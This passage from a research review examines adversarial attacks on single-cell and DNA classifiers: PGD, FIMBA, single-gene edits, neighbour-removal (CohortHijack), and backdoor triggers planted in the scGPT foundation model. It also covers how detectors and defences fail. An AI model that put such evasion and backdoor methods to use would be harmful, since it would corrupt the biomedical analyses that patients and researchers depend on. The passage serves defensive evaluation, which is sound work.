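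The UMAP plots were much less informative. For the B cells in the test half of PBMC3k, the clusters stayed in a similar arrangement after the single-gene attack on scType through ICAM1, and also after the max-change attack, which changed all but 27 genes. UMAP places cells according to their similarity to each other, so when an attack writes the same values into every B cell, the B cells remain each other's nearest neighbours and still form a separate group. A separate group in the plot is therefore no proof that its cells are still B cells.

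Feng and colleagues got a similar result with poisoned cells. In each cell, they set every expression value below two to zero and randomly changed the others while keeping the total constant. The poisoned cells were still scattered among normal ones on a UMAP plot and hard to recognise.

Heat maps look like the better check in a comparison that favours them. Fievet and colleagues drew each one from the 100 genes that best separate the clusters, added the genes they had attacked, and marked the edits with ticks along the top. An analyst who didn't know about the attack would have neither the extra rows nor the ticks. PBMC3k has about 13,700 genes, so a randomly chosen gene has a 0.7% chance of being among the 100, although a gene that can change a label is more likely than most to be among them.

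Fievet and colleagues call some of their edits undetectable. They base this claim on how the plots look and don't report a test with independent viewers or a statistical detector. A program that counts detected genes may still easily flag an edit that no one can see on a UMAP plot.

### Comparing frequency spectra

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi used a method from image security to estimate how hard their attack would be to detect. They joined the expression values of all samples into one long signal and used a Fourier transform to break it into waves of different frequencies. They did this before and after the attack, then compared the two power spectra, which show how strong each wave is, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). An SSIM of 1 means that the spectra are identical.

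The table gives the range of scores across the models attacked with FIMBA at its maximum strength. The scores for the existing attacks come from a separate comparison that presumably used the same method.

| Attack | SSIM, cancer data | SSIM, COVID-19 data |
|---|---|---|
| FIMBA | 0.893–0.907 | 0.751–0.992 |
| Random values in random genes | 0.004–0.005 | 0.003–0.041 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.963–0.986 | 0.680–0.681 |
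| FGSM | 0.851–0.893 | 0.333–0.428 |
| Pixel attack, which edits a few values | 0.999 | 0.998 |

FIMBA changed the spectrum far less than random edits did. On the COVID-19 data, FIMBA also changed the spectrum less than Auto-PGD did, but on the cancer data Auto-PGD changed it less and so was harder to detect by this measure. The pixel attack barely changed the spectrum, which suggests that spectra are a poor way to detect edits to a few genes. However, it also barely lowered accuracy, so the table contains no effective few-gene attack.

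FIMBA's scores were lower for samples that became false negatives, such as tumours that the classifier labelled healthy. They ranged from 0.349 to 0.709 on the cancer data and fell to 0.095 for the random forest on the COVID-19 data. These errors could matter most to a patient, and the attack disturbed the samples behind them much more than the high average suggests.

These scores can't go into the coverage grid because there is no threshold for calling a dataset altered. Two untouched halves of the same dataset would also have slightly different spectra. A score of 0.90 would be suspicious if the SSIM between such halves were typically 0.98, but normal if it were typically 0.85. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi report neither this baseline nor a false-alarm rate.

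The method also needs the original dataset, and a defender who has a trusted copy can find every changed value by comparing the files directly. Because the spectrum covers all samples together, the test doesn't show whether the method would reveal a change to one patient's profile.

Another problem with applying a Fourier transform to gene expression is that the result depends on the order of the genes. That order is usually arbitrary, whereas neighbouring pixels in an image are related. The values (0, 4, 0, 4) have a power spectrum of (64, 0, 64, 0), but reordering the same cell's values as (0, 0, 4, 4) gives (64, 32, 0, 32). The transform also makes a single-gene edit especially hard to see because it spreads the change evenly over all frequencies, while in the original matrix the edit affects just one row.

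At maximum strength, FIMBA copies or nearly copies a small pool of misclassified samples, so the altered dataset must contain many near-duplicates. A simple search for duplicates would probably expose the attack, even though the spectrum of the altered data looks natural.

### Training a detector on PGD

A detector trained on PGD profiles could reach perfect accuracy for the wrong reason, by recognising values that real profiles cannot contain. PGD with a budget of 0.3 gives many silent genes a value of 0.3, but in a cell with 3,000 RNA molecules the smallest possible nonzero value is 1.47. For such cells, the detector would only have to flag any profile with values between 0 and 1.47.

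This rule would also miss a PGD attack if the attacker rounds the result to whole molecules, and it would miss a single-gene edit that uses a realistic value. A max-change attack could escape it too, by switching on thousands of genes without putting any value in the gap. These failures would not show up in the detector's score on ordinary PGD profiles.

Rounding the PGD profiles before training would remove the shortcut, provided the label is still wrong after rounding. The test should then measure detection separately for each type of attack, including some that were not used in training, with the threshold fixed so that the detector flags, say, 1% of unaltered cells. A single average over all attacks could hide a complete failure on one of them. For edits to whole clusters, the test should also keep entire clusters or donors out of the training data. Otherwise the detector may just recognise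 cells from training.

A benchmark's definition of an attack can limit what it tests. *RobustCell* (2026), a framework for attacking and defending methods that analyse RNA data, defines attacks as changes to benign data that can cause a significant drop in performance. A max-change attack keeps the original label, so accuracy measured against that label doesn't drop. A benchmark that strictly followed RobustCell's definition would exclude this attack and miss the classifier's failure to react to a changed cell.

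A detector also has to withstand attackers who know how it works. An attacker with access to the detector's score could add it to the loss and search for a profile that fools both the classifier and the detector. *GenoArmory* cites the earlier example of defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the softened outputs of a first so that the second model's decisions change more smoothly. Carlini and Wagner later defeated this defence with inputs designed for it.

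### Does protection carry over to other attacks?

*GenoArmory* offers the most direct evidence on this question, but it covers DNA sequence models rather than gene-expression classifiers. It tested five models on 26 datasets with four attacks. Two of the attacks, BertAttack and TextFooler, come from language research and replace pieces of the sequence. TextFooler starts with the pieces that matter most to the prediction, and BertAttack uses a language model to choose replacements that fit the context.

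Without any defence, the average loss of model accuracy was 39% under PGD, 95% under TextFooler and 99% under BertAttack. Testing with PGD alone would have made these models look far more robust than they are. PGD's success rate also varied by dataset, from 0% to 97% for the model HyenaDNA.

*GenoArmory* then compared several ways of training the models to resist attack:

- FreeLB uses gradient-based changes built up over several PGD steps.
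- Ordinary adversarial training adds examples made with TextFooler.
- ADFAR adds signals for detecting anomalies and limits based on word frequency.
- GenoAdv is a collection of examples made with BertAttack, TextFooler and FIMBA.

The table gives the share of accuracy that the models kept under attack, averaged over the five models.

| Training | PGD | TextFooler | BertAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
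| No defence | 60.9% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| FreeLB | 77.0% | 33.3% | 2.0% |
| TextFooler examples | 75.6% | 37.1% | 1.2% |
| ADFAR | 69.9% | 49.8% | 7.3% |
| GenoAdv examples | 75.2% | 37.6% | 2.5% |

Training with PGD can also protect against some attacks that replace letters. FreeLB, which trains this way, helped against TextFooler nearly as much as training on TextFooler's own examples did, but it did almost nothing against BertAttack. Training on TextFooler's examples protected against PGD almost as well as FreeLB did.

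Protection therefore carried over between very different attacks but not between TextFooler and BertAttack, which both replace pieces of DNA. Training on TextFooler examples raised the accuracy kept under BertAttack only from 1.0% to 1.2%, and even GenoAdv, which includes BertAttack examples, raised it only to 2.5%. *GenoArmory* reports a 34.71% improvement from GenoAdv over training on TextFooler examples, but averaged over all 15 combinations of model and attack, the share of accuracy kept rose only from 38.0% to 38.4%.

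The benefit also depends on the model. Storing a model's internal numbers with only eight bits reduced BertAttack's success rate from 96% to 59% on DNABERT-2 but had almost no effect on the Nucleotide Transformer, where the rate stayed above 99%. A coverage grid is therefore valid only for the classifier tested.

It is not clear whether *GenoArmory* generated new attacks against each retrained model or reused sequences that fooled the original. Reused sequences would make every defence look better than it is, because retraining changes which sequences fool a model.

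The comparison with gene expression is loose because an expression value can change by any amount, while a DNA letter is either replaced or not, and *GenoArmory* excludes RNA models. BertAttack can replace many pieces of one sequence, so it isn't equivalent to editing a single gene. None of the tests checks whether labels stay the same when they should change. The results are still a reason to measure transfer between attacks instead of assuming it from how similar the attacks seem.

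A small test of this kind on expression profiles could compare three copies of scMLP, one trained normally, one on PGD profiles and one on single-gene edits, with every attack rerun from scratch on each copy. Sadria and colleagues' adversarial training covers one part of this comparison, and adverSCarial already contains the attacks for most of the rest.

### Filtering poisoned training data

*OmicsDefense* reports a much better result than any of these, but against a different threat. It defends pretrained single-cell models against backdoors like the one Feng and colleagues planted in scGPT, where a particular alteration, called the trigger, produces the attacker's label.

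Weighted Divergence Filtering screens for the poisoned cells that plant the backdoor during training. In tests on seven models (including scGPT and Geneformer) and two datasets (human pancreas and myeloid cells), it cut the success rate of backdoor attacks by an average of 98.7% while preserving accuracy on clean data. A relative reduction of this size would lower the success rate of Feng and colleagues' attack on scGPT from 97.6% to about 1.3%.

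The filter removes poisoned cells from the training data, but PGD, single-gene edits and max-change edits can exploit what a classifier has learned from clean data. If scType gives ICAM1 too much influence, no poisoned cell is responsible, so the filter has nothing to remove.

Testing a model with PGD may not reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it receives the trigger. Feng and colleagues' poisoned scGPT model was 96.2% accurate on clean cells, compared with 96.8% for the normal model. PGD makes small changes in the direction of the gradient, and nothing directs it toward a trigger that sets hundreds of weakly expressed genes to zero.

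A check on the input might still catch a trigger when someone uses it. In a 3,000-molecule cell, zeroing every log-normalised value below two removes all genes with one molecule and keeps those with two or more. A real cell has many genes with one molecule, so their absence would be suspicious. The random changes that Feng and colleagues made to the other genes could partly hide this pattern.

### Attacks that leave the profile intact

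All the checks on profiles are designed to catch wrong labels that result from an altered profile. *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations* separates errors in experiments and data curation from the effects of processing choices, such as how the data are normalised or how a model represents a cell. When a processing choice causes the wrong label, a tampering detector may have nothing to flag, because the measurements are correct.

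CohortHijack exploits a design choice in many annotation programs, which first predict each cell's type from its own profile and then adjust the prediction using similar cells. In Vashagh and Vashagh's main experiment, the final score for a type is the average of the probability from the cell's own profile and a weighted average of the probabilities for its 25 nearest neighbours.

Suppose a cell's own profile gives type A a probability of 0.45 and type B 0.55, while its neighbours average 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. The final score for A is (0.45 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.525, so the label is A. An attacker then removes three neighbours that each had a probability of 0.9 for A, and the three next-nearest cells, each with 0.2 for A, take their places. The neighbours' average for A falls to 0.516 and the final score to 0.483, which changes the label to B.

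Vashagh and Vashagh selected 300 target cells for each combination of classifier and dataset, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly but with less certainty. They tried removing 5% of the other cells at random, removing the nearest ones, and removing cells with the target's label. On Paul15, they also searched for the cells whose removal did the most damage, starting from eight different orderings of the candidates and removing them in groups of three. The table shows the share of targets whose label changed.

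| Dataset and classifier | Random cells | Nearest cells | Cells with the same label | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul15, linear SVM | 1.63% | 11.33% | 17.39% | 24.33% |
| Paul15, logistic regression | 1.37% | 9.33% | 15.00% | 19.67% |
| PBMC3k, linear SVM | 0.37% | 4.67% | 5.67% | not run |

The 24.33% is 73 of the 300 targets. Paul15 has 2,730 cells, about 35% of them in the test set, so the median removal of 0.64% in successful searches is about six cells. On average, fewer than 0.4% of the other cells checked changed label, so a defender who looks only at the dataset's overall composition would see almost no difference.

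PBMC3k was more stable, probably because its cell types are more distinct. Vashagh and Vashagh suggest that the risk is greater where cell types overlap or one develops into another, because a cell's own profile then identifies its type less clearly.

They also tested CellTypist, a widely used annotation program that can give a whole cluster its most common label. Its predictions for individual profiles stayed the same in all 840 tests. Among 30 targets whose individual label differed from their cluster's, removing a random 1% of the cells changed 27% of the final labels on average, and removing the nearest 1% changed 47%. Among 30 targets whose two labels agreed, the rates were 4% and 3%.

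This experiment shows that CellTypist's labels are unstable more than it shows that an attacker can control them precisely. CellTypist rebuilds all its clusters after each removal, and about 10% of the other cells changed label too. Ordinary quality control also removes cells, so two laboratories that filter the same data slightly differently could get different labels without any attack.

Vashagh and Vashagh recommend reporting each cell's individual label alongside its final one and flagging cells where the two differ. This should help with accidental instability, but it can fail after an attack. In the example with types A and B, the cell's profile gives it the individual label B, but its neighbours make the final label A, so the cell is flagged before the attack. The attack changes the final label to B, which matches the individual label and removes the flag. They don't report how often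 the new label matched the individual one, so it is unclear how many attacks would escape detection.

They also recommend repeating the annotation on several subsets of the cells and reporting how stable each label is. Cells with unstable labels could receive a broader label, such as "T cell" instead of a specific T-cell type, or go to an expert for review. Repeating the annotation could reveal uncertainty that confidence scores don't reflect, since a cell's confidence score before the attack did not consistently predict whether its label would change.

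Removing 5% of the cells at random changed only 1.63% of the SVM targets on Paul15, while the search changed 24.33%, so a few random subsets would miss most of the vulnerable cells. A better test would leave out the cells with the most influence. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) gives an efficient way to estimate this kind of sensitivity for a different task, finding genes whose activity differs between groups of cells. Annotation programs would need their own version of the method.

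The study covers only two datasets, two linear classifiers and one CellTypist model, and it doesn't test the proposed remedies. A defender may have only the post-attack dataset, and repeating the annotation on it can't bring back the missing cells. Comparing the list of cells with the original sequencing output would reveal the removals. To tell an attack from routine filtering, the laboratory would also need a recorded reason for each missing cell.
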